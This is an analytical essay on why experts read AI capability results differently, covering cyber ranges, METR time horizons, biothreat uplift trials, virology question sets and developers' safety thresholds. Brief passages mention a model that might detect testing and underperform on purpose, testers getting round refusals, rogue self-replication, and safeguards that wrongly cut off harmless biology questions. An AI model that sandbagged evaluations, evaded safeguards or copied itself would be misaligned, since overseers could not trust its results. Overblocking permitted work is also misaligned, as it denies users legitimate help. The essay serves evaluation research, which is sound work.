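# How experts draw opposite conclusions from the same AI capability results

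## What capability tests report and who reads them

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, not what it tends to do or what harm follows from its use. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a new model from the developer Anthropic had taken over a simulated company network from start to finish in three of ten attempts. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* presented this result as a warning about the speed of AI development, while Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, concluded that it was still unclear whether the model posed a fundamental threat to cybersecurity.

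Both outlets read the post correctly. AISI wrote that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. One outlet led with the first statement and the other with the second. Similar disputes arose from 2024 through 2026 in biology, software and hacking, and most of them started from one of four kinds of result.

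### Four kinds of result

The cheapest capability test is a set of questions with known answers, on which researchers compare a model's score with that of human experts. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to find out how well models can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-fields. The test measures whether the model's answers match the answer key. To conclude from a high score that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, a reader has to assume that a would-be attacker would know what to ask, would notice a wrong answer, could carry out the advice by hand and had a laboratory.

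Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures, and it varies considerably even among biology tests. Ho and Berg give ProtocolQA as a doubtful case. Models taking this test must find errors planted in published laboratory protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

Trials with people address the question more directly by measuring uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. The cleanest way to measure it is to assign people to the two conditions at random. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI models, 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6%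 of those with only the internet. The researchers observed physical products such as living cells and assembled DNA, so readers don't have to guess whether written advice would work in a laboratory. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and kept the tasks separate. Anyone drawing a conclusion about a real attacker has to account for the difficulty of obtaining a laboratory and materials and of combining the tasks, and judge how far newer models differ from those of mid-2025.

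The word "uplift" covers very different experiments. In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that, on tasks done entirely on a computer, beginners with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Someone who cites "the uplift evidence" could mean either study.

There are far fewer uplift trials than question sets because trials cost much more. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that a new question set costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while an uplift trial with enough participants costs millions. Researchers can run a question set on every new model, but they might manage a large trial only once a year, and developers release new models in the meantime.

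To test hacking ability, testers have the model attack a simulated network, or cyber range, and count the steps it completes. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview has completed all 32 steps, but it averaged 22 per attempt. The testers give the model access to the network at the start, post no defenders and don't penalize it for setting off alarms. Anyone who claims that the model endangers a bank or a hospital therefore also has to show how it would get into the real network and give a reason to think that the people guarding that network would fail to stop it.

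The last kind of result expresses ability in human working time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals, known as baseliners, to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs AI models on the same tasks and estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon means the model has roughly even odds of completing a task that takes a capable newcomer to the project two hours. It does not mean that the model works unattended for two hours, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human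 Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the horizon for leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week.

People use this measure to argue about timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some very high level of ability, such as automating AI research. METR's staff observe whether AI passes or fails self-contained tasks, most of which a computer can score. A forecaster must also assume that the growth will continue and that messier work will follow the same curve. Even estimating how much AI speeds up research today requires more data. A METR researcher pointed out in a January note (METR, 2026) that someone would have to measure the time people spend writing prompts, waiting and checking the output.

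METR has since tried to test some of the untidy work directly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

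### Thresholds, safeguards and release

Developers use these results to make decisions. Several have published policies with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have committed to add safeguards or take other action. OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking is called Critical. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this level.

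OpenAI then added extra safeguards, training Astra to resist attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking. On the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. OpenAI also applied stricter rules to accounts it considered higher-risk. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company released the model in stages, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying subscribers over the following days. Anthropic had been more restrictive with Mythos Preview, suggesting, as Quinn reported, that the model was too dangerous for public release.

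The phrase "cannot rule out" in these announcements reflects a rule-out standard, the policy of acting as if a danger is present until evidence excludes it. Anthropic applied this standard in 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against help with biological and other mass-casualty weapons, because it judged that it could no longer clearly exclude the risk. Readers misunderstand such an announcement if they think Anthropic found the model dangerous, or if they object that nobody has proved any danger, since the policy doesn't require proof. Ho and Berg thought the existing tests gave no strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified.

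SecureBio defends the standard by arguing that wrongly dismissing a catastrophic risk does far more harm than a false alarm. But the standard requires tests that models can fail, because a test that every leading model passes cannot rule out any risk. Many of the older biology question sets are saturated, meaning that models score so near the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

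Some thresholds concern the pace of AI research. Anthropic has one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which it defines as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In November 2026 the company told investors that it might meet this threshold very soon. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it.

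### Who reads the results

A developer has to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. Government institutes work on a broader problem. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says its measurements are meant to help governments prepare, and AISI's colleagues at the National Cyber Security Centre turn the findings into advice for businesses. An attack on a poorly defended network matters to that audience because many organisations have such networks.

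Independent evaluators get narrower assignments. When METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it considered whether the model posed risks by automating AI research or by "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside anyone's control. METR's independence was limited, since it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Ho and Berg still trust third parties more than developers, because a developer has an incentive to test or report too little to avoid trouble for its own product.

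Epoch AI, the research group that published Ho and Berg's review, also measures general ability. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models that scored highest on its capability index.

Specialists in biology or security look for the obstacle that currently stops attackers and ask whether the test covers it. Partly for this reason, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, sorts its challenges by difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that success on "Hard" challenges rose from 17% to 39% between two OpenAI models, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges.

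Specialists are usually arguing about a threat model, which is a stated account of who would cause harm, by what steps, and which step currently stops them. Two biologists can accept every number in a trial and still disagree about its importance because they have different attackers in mind. SecureBio warns that evidence about complete beginners may not persuade an official who worries mostly about people with some training.

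Outside critics tend to ask what a chart leaves out. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic complaint that every available score measures only something related to capability. No scale exists on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, so "a big leap" may reflect the scale used.

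### What readers bring with them

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a new result. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that result is if the claim is true than if it is false.

A model that could coach a beginner through making a virus would probably outscore virologists on written questions. But so might a model that knows the literature and is no use to a beginner at the bench, so the likelihood ratio is modest and a high score should not change anyone's estimate of the model's coaching ability very much. A low score would be more informative, provided that the testers had tried hard to get the model's best work, because a good coach would rarely do badly. Ho and Berg likewise argue that poor results on these tests are reassuring and good ones are highly ambiguous. Two people who agree on all of this will still reach different conclusions if one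 started out thinking it very likely that the model could coach a beginner and the other thought it far-fetched.

### When the numbers themselves differ

Some experts only appear to disagree, because they are looking at different things. AISI's later post on Mythos Preview covers a newer version of the model, which Anthropic had supplied under the same name. The post reports six successes in ten attempts at "The Last Ones", compared with three in the April post, and says the newer version completed a second range that the earlier one had not.

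The test can also change. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score for the Virology Capabilities Test that leaves out the 172 questions with images, out of 279 in total, and warns readers not to treat it as a score on the whole test. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks. The estimates shifted somewhat but mostly stayed within the original margins of error.

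Other studies keep the same data but change the analysis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated METR's horizons with a more flexible statistical model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, but that their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. So a critic of one model's horizon and a defender of the overall trend may both be right.

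Even the doubling time depends on the period measured. Newsroom America reported that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the figure in the 2025 paper was about seven months, for models released from 2019 to 2025. Using METR's later results and an 80% success threshold, AISI estimates 4.2 months for models released since late 2024.

Sometimes one side of a disagreement has seen more evidence than the other. METR's evaluators read internal material for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so the public has to judge the conclusion without it. Even with access, METR described much of the redacted evidence as open to "multiple plausible interpretations".

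## OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 and biological threats

In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial of whether GPT-4, then its most powerful model, helped people find information about making biological weapons. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the result doesn't show how risky current models are, but the dispute over it is still instructive because both sides argued from the same published figures. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found plenty of reason to worry.

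### The trial and its results

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 people. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use the internet alone and 25 to use both the internet and GPT-4.

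Every participant answered five written questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Graders scored the answers out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which came from people with GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long participants took and asked how hard they found each task. Nobody did laboratory work, so the trial measured only access to information.

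Experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. Among students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. OpenAI found no gain in innovation or speed. It warned that the completeness scores might partly reflect writing habits, since a model produces long, detailed text while a person searching the web doesn't always write down every detail.

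None of these differences was statistically significant. A difference usually counts as significant if its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large, is below 0.05.

### The correction for multiple comparisons

OpenAI used a stricter cutoff because it ran many tests. With a cutoff of 0.05, a single test of a useless treatment has a 5% chance of a false positive. Ten independent tests have about a 40% chance of producing at least one, because the chance of avoiding a false positive in all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

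The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the cutoff by the number of tests. With ten tests, each p-value must be 0.005 or lower (0.05 ÷ 10). The chance of getting even one false positive then stays at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive, if independent | Bonferroni cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10 (accuracy at five stages, two cohorts) | 40% | 0.005 |
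| 50 (five measures at five stages, two cohorts) | 92% | 0.001 |

OpenAI tested all five measures at all five stages in both cohorts. That makes 50 tests, though OpenAI did not state the total, and gives a significance cutoff of 0.001 (0.05 divided by 50).

Such a strict cutoff makes real effects easy to miss. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test at 0.05 has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). At 0.001, the difference has to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects. It also disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested that measure alone, with no correction.

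Marcus based his critique on that footnote. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is appropriate for "fishing expeditions", where a researcher makes many comparisons with no prior hypothesis and reports whichever one looks interesting. The obvious question in this trial, from the start, was whether a language model makes people more accurate. Marcus would have pooled the accuracy scores and run one test. He said OpenAI had done the reverse of the familiar abuse of statistics, in which researchers run tests until something comes out significant, though he thought this was probably an accident.

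He was right that a single question fixed in advance needs no correction. But OpenAI had measured five things, and a reader who settles on accuracy after seeing which measures rose is also partly choosing the question to fit the results. One compromise would be to total each person's scores across the stages and correct only for the five measures, which gives a cutoff of 0.01 within a cohort. The footnote gives no p-value, so we can't tell from it whether total accuracy would have passed. OpenAI's tests were also one-sided, meaning they looked only for improvement. That is reasonable in a study of danger, but it makes significance easier to reach than in the more common two-sided test. Studies in which many teams analyse one dataset have found that choices like these can change a conclusion even when nobody makes an arithmetical mistake.

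### Four experts against one

Marcus also drew on a second analysis, in which OpenAI counted the people who scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, a level it had chosen as one that would raise concern. At the fourth stage, formulation, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. Marcus wrote that one could read this as experts being four times as likely to succeed with the model, and he found it shocking that neither OpenAI nor the press had mentioned it.

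The fourfold ratio rests on only five people. If GPT-4 made no difference, and these five would have reached 8 in either group, the random assignment works like dealing 50 cards, five of them marked, into two piles of 25. There are 2,118,760 possible positions for the five marked cards. In 316,250 of them, four land in the GPT-4 pile and one in the other, and in 53,130 all five land in the GPT-4 pile. Together these make up 17.4% of the total. Splits just as lopsided in the other direction are equally likely, so about one trial in three would produce a gap at least this wide by chance. This corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.35 on Fisher's exact test.

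The approximate 95% confidence interval for this ratio, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, is about 0.5 to 33, so the model might have halved the experts' chances or multiplied them many times over. OpenAI applied a related test, Barnard's, at each stage and found nothing significant either. Marcus had also picked the most striking of five stages, and corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to discount that kind of selection. He did ask for a larger follow-up, with good reason, since the same rates in groups of 100 (16 against 4) would give a p-value of about 0.01.

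Marcus also pointed out that at all five stages, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it. Five coin tosses all come up tails only about 3% of the time, so he considered the pattern significant "even by that crude measure". A statistically minded colleague who had read his draft made a similar point about average accuracy, which was higher with GPT-4 in 9 of 10 comparisons across the two cohorts.

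Unlike coin tosses, the five comparisons are not independent, because the same 50 experts answered all five questions. If chance had put more of the able or patient experts in the GPT-4 group, that group would have tended to do better at every stage. In the extreme case, where one stage's result fixes all the others, the probability of five out of five is one half. If the differences at the five stages had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, it would be one in six. Nobody has established the true figure, but 1 in 32 is too low if people who do well at one stage tend to do well at the others. The count of 9 in 10 has the same weakness, because each cohort supplied five of the comparisons.

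Totalling each person's accuracy scores avoids the problem, since each person then contributes one number. So the best evidence for Marcus's view is the result in OpenAI's footnote, and his coin-toss argument adds little to it. That result makes a real gain in accuracy more likely than not, at least for readers who already thought one plausible, but it falls far short of establishing a fourfold gain.

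Marcus's more general point, that failing to find an effect doesn't show there is none, is right whether or not the Bonferroni correction was appropriate. It counts against the words "at most" in OpenAI's summary, because a claim that uplift is at most mild has to be based on the top of the confidence interval, and OpenAI's headline figures were only averages. OpenAI is also right to be cautious about what the scores mean in practice. A gain of less than one point on a written test, with no laboratory work, doesn't show that anyone came closer to having a weapon.

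The trial also cannot support Marcus's inference that experts gain more than novices. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. The students were also more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, so the company declined to compare the two cohorts. OpenAI corrected the difference in models in its next trial, reported in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), by randomly assigning both experts and novices to the internet, the ordinary model or a version that did not refuse.

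### OpenAI's doubts and the press's certainty

OpenAI was less reassuring than much of the coverage. It wrote that the research version of GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". It also questioned its own statistics. Standard methods aim to prevent false positives, but OpenAI wanted a "tripwire", an early signal that a model had become dangerous. Like SecureBio, it worried more about missed dangers than about false alarms. On that reasoning, Bonferroni was an odd choice, since it reduces false alarms but misses more real effects. OpenAI added that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous, which a significance test cannot determine.

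Quartz nevertheless reported that GPT-4 "doesn't pose a risk" of helping people create biological threats. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave the same averages that Marcus found alarming but called the added risk "negligible" and welcomed the result as an "antidote" to alarmism. On the other side, *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024) quoted a joke from the technology site Gizmodo about how little a few percentage points matter when the outcome is the end of humanity.

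Matthew Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, took neither side. Walsh thought that even "at most a mild uplift" might overstate the result, because OpenAI had tested whether people could find information, not whether they could create a threat. Walsh also pointed to a feature of the scoring that had not come up in the argument over the Bonferroni correction. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. If GPT-4 helped mainly with later steps, some of that help would not have appeared in the scores.

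One of Walsh's criticisms seems mistaken. Walsh wrote that OpenAI used a single threat scenario, but the company says each of its five tasks involved a different process and a different biological agent.

### RAND's null result

Six days before OpenAI's study appeared, the research organisation RAND published a null result of its own. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three plan an attack on paper over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models, which RAND did not name. Eight specialists judged the plans on a nine-point scale. Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, with a p-value of 0.64.

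RAND's comparison rests on only 12 plans. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence, lists RAND's sample as 45 people and OpenAI's as 100, which makes the two trials look closer in size than they were. The 45 people were the 36 members of the teams that wrote these plans and nine people in three extra teams. RAND's published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues said they could have detected a change of about one point, and that detecting a change of 0.22 points would take ten times the sample. Precision improves only with the square root of sample size, so even that sample would probably have been too small.

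*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses likelihood ratios to judge how far such a result should move a reader. In a trial as imprecise as RAND's, a true benefit of half a point would fail to reach significance about 83% of the time, and no benefit at all would do so 95% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.87, which is close to 1, so a reader who learns only that the difference was "not significant" should hardly change their mind about a benefit of that size. The confidence interval is more informative because it makes a benefit of a full point look unlikely.

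RAND's result also reflects both the models' capabilities and their refusals to answer. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. Partway through, the researchers added a team skilled at getting round safeguards, and its plan scored highest of all 15. The researchers attributed the score to careful reading of the scientific literature, not to the model. The plan also didn't go through the panel discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Walsh concluded that who is on a team probably matters more than whether the team has a chatbot.

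Mouton and colleagues wrote in their report that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023, but also that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". In a press release quoted by Walsh, RAND said without qualification that language models do not increase the risk of such an attack by non-state actors. Mouton was more careful in remarks reported by DailyAI, saying that future models might supply the knowledge that current ones could not.

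Policy documents repeated the stronger version. *Public Safety*, part of a July 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, states that no current model offered uplift over information on the internet. The agency cites RAND for several nearby points, but not for this claim. Details also changed in later accounts. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe RAND's study as a test of GPT-4, although RAND had deliberately withheld the models' names.

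At the end of 2025 RAND published a paper with nearly the opposite message. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that three models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user, and that flawed assessments might create a "false sense of security". Both RAND papers can be right, since they examined models from different years. They also used different kinds of evidence. Brent and McKelvey questioned the models and judged the answers accurate, but they had no comparison group with only the internet, so they could not measure uplift, which the 2024 trials had tried to do and later randomised trials did on a larger scale.

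## Reasoning models that outscore virologists

In April 2025 a team mainly from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high on it as expert virologists did. o3 was a reasoning model, which worked through intermediate steps before answering, and it was far stronger than the models in the 2024 trials by OpenAI and RAND. The argument that followed was more about whether such a model brought anyone closer to making a weapon than about the score itself.

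### How SecureBio built the test

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 troubleshooting questions from their own laboratory work. Each had at least a year of graduate research experience, and the average was nearly six. Other experts reviewed and edited every question in a double-blind process, and SecureBio dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. SecureBio kept out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous.

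In the format that SecureBio recommends and used for the experts, people see a list of statements and must select all the correct ones and no others, with no partial credit. This makes lucky guesses rare, but it also magnifies differences in accuracy on single statements. Someone who judges single statements correctly 74% of the time, with independent mistakes, will get a five-statement question completely right only 22% of the time. Someone who is right about 85% of statements will manage 44%. The experts averaged 22.1% and o3 scored 43.8%, so a fairly small advantage on single statements could have doubled the score. The experts' average also doesn't mean that virologists are usually wrong about their own field.

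SecureBio gave each virologist questions from the areas of expertise they had named. o3's 43.8% is for the whole test, so it and the virologists' average come from different sets of questions. Comparing each virologist with the model on the same questions is fairer, and on that measure o3 beat 94% of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% overall and reached the 81st percentile of virologists. An October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% and reached the 75th.

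Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. Reasoning models didn't exist yet, so reasoning didn't create the lead over experts, though it may have widened it. OpenAI and RAND had published their null results on older models only a month earlier, so on this measure those results were out of date within about a month.

The answer key records what a few virologists agreed was the right way to solve each problem. SecureBio was surprised at how often individual experts missed that consensus, and suggests that models do well because they have learned the views of many specialists from papers, forums and patents. In a few cases, several models consistently gave answers that differed from the key, and SecureBio began to wonder how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard. A high score therefore shows that a model can predict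 what a small panel of virologists would advise, which is usually a good guide to what works but isn't the same as a successful experiment. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, omits this distinction when it cites o3's score as expert-level performance on "practical virology tasks".

### Scores in 2026

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify for free, now score well above experts on similar questions. Reflection compared its own model, Beam, with 12 others, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the following scores.

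| Question set | Expert reference | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (revised, text only) | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 61% | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

SecureBio says the table's reference scores are higher than the typical expert's on every test except the virology one. The virology scores can't be compared with o3's 43.8%, because SecureBio has revised the questions and Reflection left out those with images.

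Of the four tests, the pathogen test is the closest to the danger that worries people, because biosecurity experts chose the pathogens for their potential use as weapons. Even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3% on it. The top five scored within one percentage point of each other, so the test hardly distinguishes between them, although all are far from full marks.

Rankings also depend on the kind of test. Beam came first on the pathogen questions but eleventh, near the bottom, on each of two small tests that required models to use software for multi-step design work. Someone deciding which model was more dangerous would therefore have ranked Beam very differently depending on which tests they used.

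### Why a low score says more than a high one

In a June 2025 review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg examined the biology tests of eight developers. They considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than the other common question sets because it targets practical know-how instead of textbook facts. They accepted that a model beating experts on it somewhat supports the idea that AI could help an amateur, but they remained sceptical of inferring real help from any test in this format.

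A low score can be much more informative than a high one, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that a model able to coach a beginner to success would outscore experts 95% of the time, and that a model unable to do so would still outscore them 60% of the time. A reader who gives a new model a 20% chance of being able to coach a beginner should raise that to about 28% after a high score, but lower it to about 3% after a low one. If models unable to coach a beginner outscored experts 90% of the time, a high score would raise the estimate only from 20% to 21%. High scores have probably become less informative in this way since 2025, as even middling models have passed the experts.

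Even a low score can mislead. Reflection counted a refusal on the virology questions as a wrong answer, so a model that often refused could score low even if it was able to answer correctly. SecureBio warns that scores usually understate what a model can do, because a determined user can give it better tools, train it further or spend longer on the prompts. A model might also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform.

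In the documentation for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic called the virology test saturated because the model had passed the expert average. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake. The best score at the time was o3's 43.8%, which left room for improvement unless half the questions had faulty answers, and they found that implausible. Scores above 50% on the revised version suggest they were right, though the revision itself may account for some of the rise.

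Developers also rely on private tests, and Ho and Berg found that outsiders could learn very little from them. For Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The company said that people with only the internet scored 25%, and that a fivefold improvement would indicate significant additional risk. Five times 25% is 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%. Anthropic had not published the scale's range or the marking scheme, or explained how it chose the threshold.

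Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed marking scheme might help an attacker. SecureBio points out that the more closely a test matches a real threat, the stronger the case for keeping it private, and suggests letting outside auditors see the questions. But an attacker would learn nothing from the range of a scale. Ho and Berg concluded that they mostly had to trust the developers' account of the results, and they found no published biology results for four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek).

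### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The model's *System card* (2025) covers about ten kinds of biology test, including planning trials, questioning by experts and virology problems. In line with its rule-out standard, Anthropic called the protections "precautionary and provisional" and did not say that Opus 4 had reached that level of capability.

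OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system as having "High" biological capability under its safety policy and added the corresponding safeguards.

The rule-out standard can disrupt harmless use, though. When users of Claude Fable 5 asked about biology, Anthropic's safeguards sometimes switched them to a less capable model, even for everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced these switches by about 85%. So the original safeguards had interrupted a great deal of harmless use, although Anthropic corrected this within months. Anthropic now offers vetted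 biomedical researchers a version of its current model with fewer restrictions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

A more serious objection is that one company's safeguards do little if an attacker can use a different model. Reflection gave the 13 open-weight models high-risk biology requests that they should refuse. Beam refused 64.6% of them, and ten of the other models refused 35.9% or fewer. People can also modify open-weight models to remove the refusals. Anthropic's safeguards still matter to the extent that Claude is better than these models at whatever an attacker needs, but scores on virology questions are no longer much evidence that it is.

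Reflection drew nearly the opposite conclusion from high scores. It rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" because Beam adds nothing material to what comparable open-weight models already offer. This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but it has a weakness as a general policy. Each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so many small improvements could make open models very dangerous without any developer having to report a material increase.

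### What Anthropic now claims

By 2026 Anthropic had gone further than saying it could not rule out a danger. It now uses two thresholds. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and a model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September, the company stated that the model has CB-1 capabilities but judged, "with some uncertainty", that it falls short of CB-2. Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same two conclusions in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, noting that the newer model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

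Anthropic's open question has moved from whether a model can help an amateur to whether it can stand in for a top specialist. Multiple-choice questions are little use for testing this, so the company relies heavily on experts to judge long pieces of work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results for the November model, Mythos 5.2. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on difficult scientific problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often overestimated how new an idea was, and cited papers only superficially connected to the problem.

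The increase from 8.4 to 15 days of work saved and the low feasibility scores support different conclusions. A reader worried about the trend will notice that the time saved nearly doubled between two models released within two months of each other. Anthropic put more weight on feasibility, because an impractical plan doesn't replace an expert, however quickly someone can produce it. If speed were the only issue, I would add that saved time matters most to people who already know which ideas are bad.

 

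Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed the higher threshold, but complained that Anthropic had never said what result would have crossed it. If each model is only slightly better than the last, there may be no obvious moment to raise the alarm. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the existing thresholds and adding warning levels between them, each tied to a particular obstacle that a model has reduced.

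*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also accepts Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 but criticises the evidence for it. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human-run evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may be too low. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the biological and chemical risks, although it had let outsiders study the model for other risks. More experts and an outside check would make it easier to tell whether the verdict depended on a few people's opinions, though it would still require judgement.

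### Whether laboratory skill can be written down

Much of what virologists know is tacit knowledge, practical skill that they learn by doing and in conversation with colleagues, and that written instructions convey poorly. SecureBio designed its questions to test some of this knowledge. It argues that a student can now describe a failed experiment to a model and get advice comparable to a senior colleague's. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, likewise argues that language models can substitute for knowledge that once took decades to acquire.

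One objection is that a beginner wouldn't know enough to ask such detailed questions. SecureBio replies that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can bring people to the point where they need an expert. That may be true of people who realise they are stuck, but the expert who wrote each question had already noticed the problem and picked out the details that mattered. A beginner would have to do both alone. When SecureBio asked some of its virologists whether a model this good would help them, almost all expected large gains in productivity, but none was using language models at work, so their answers were predictions.

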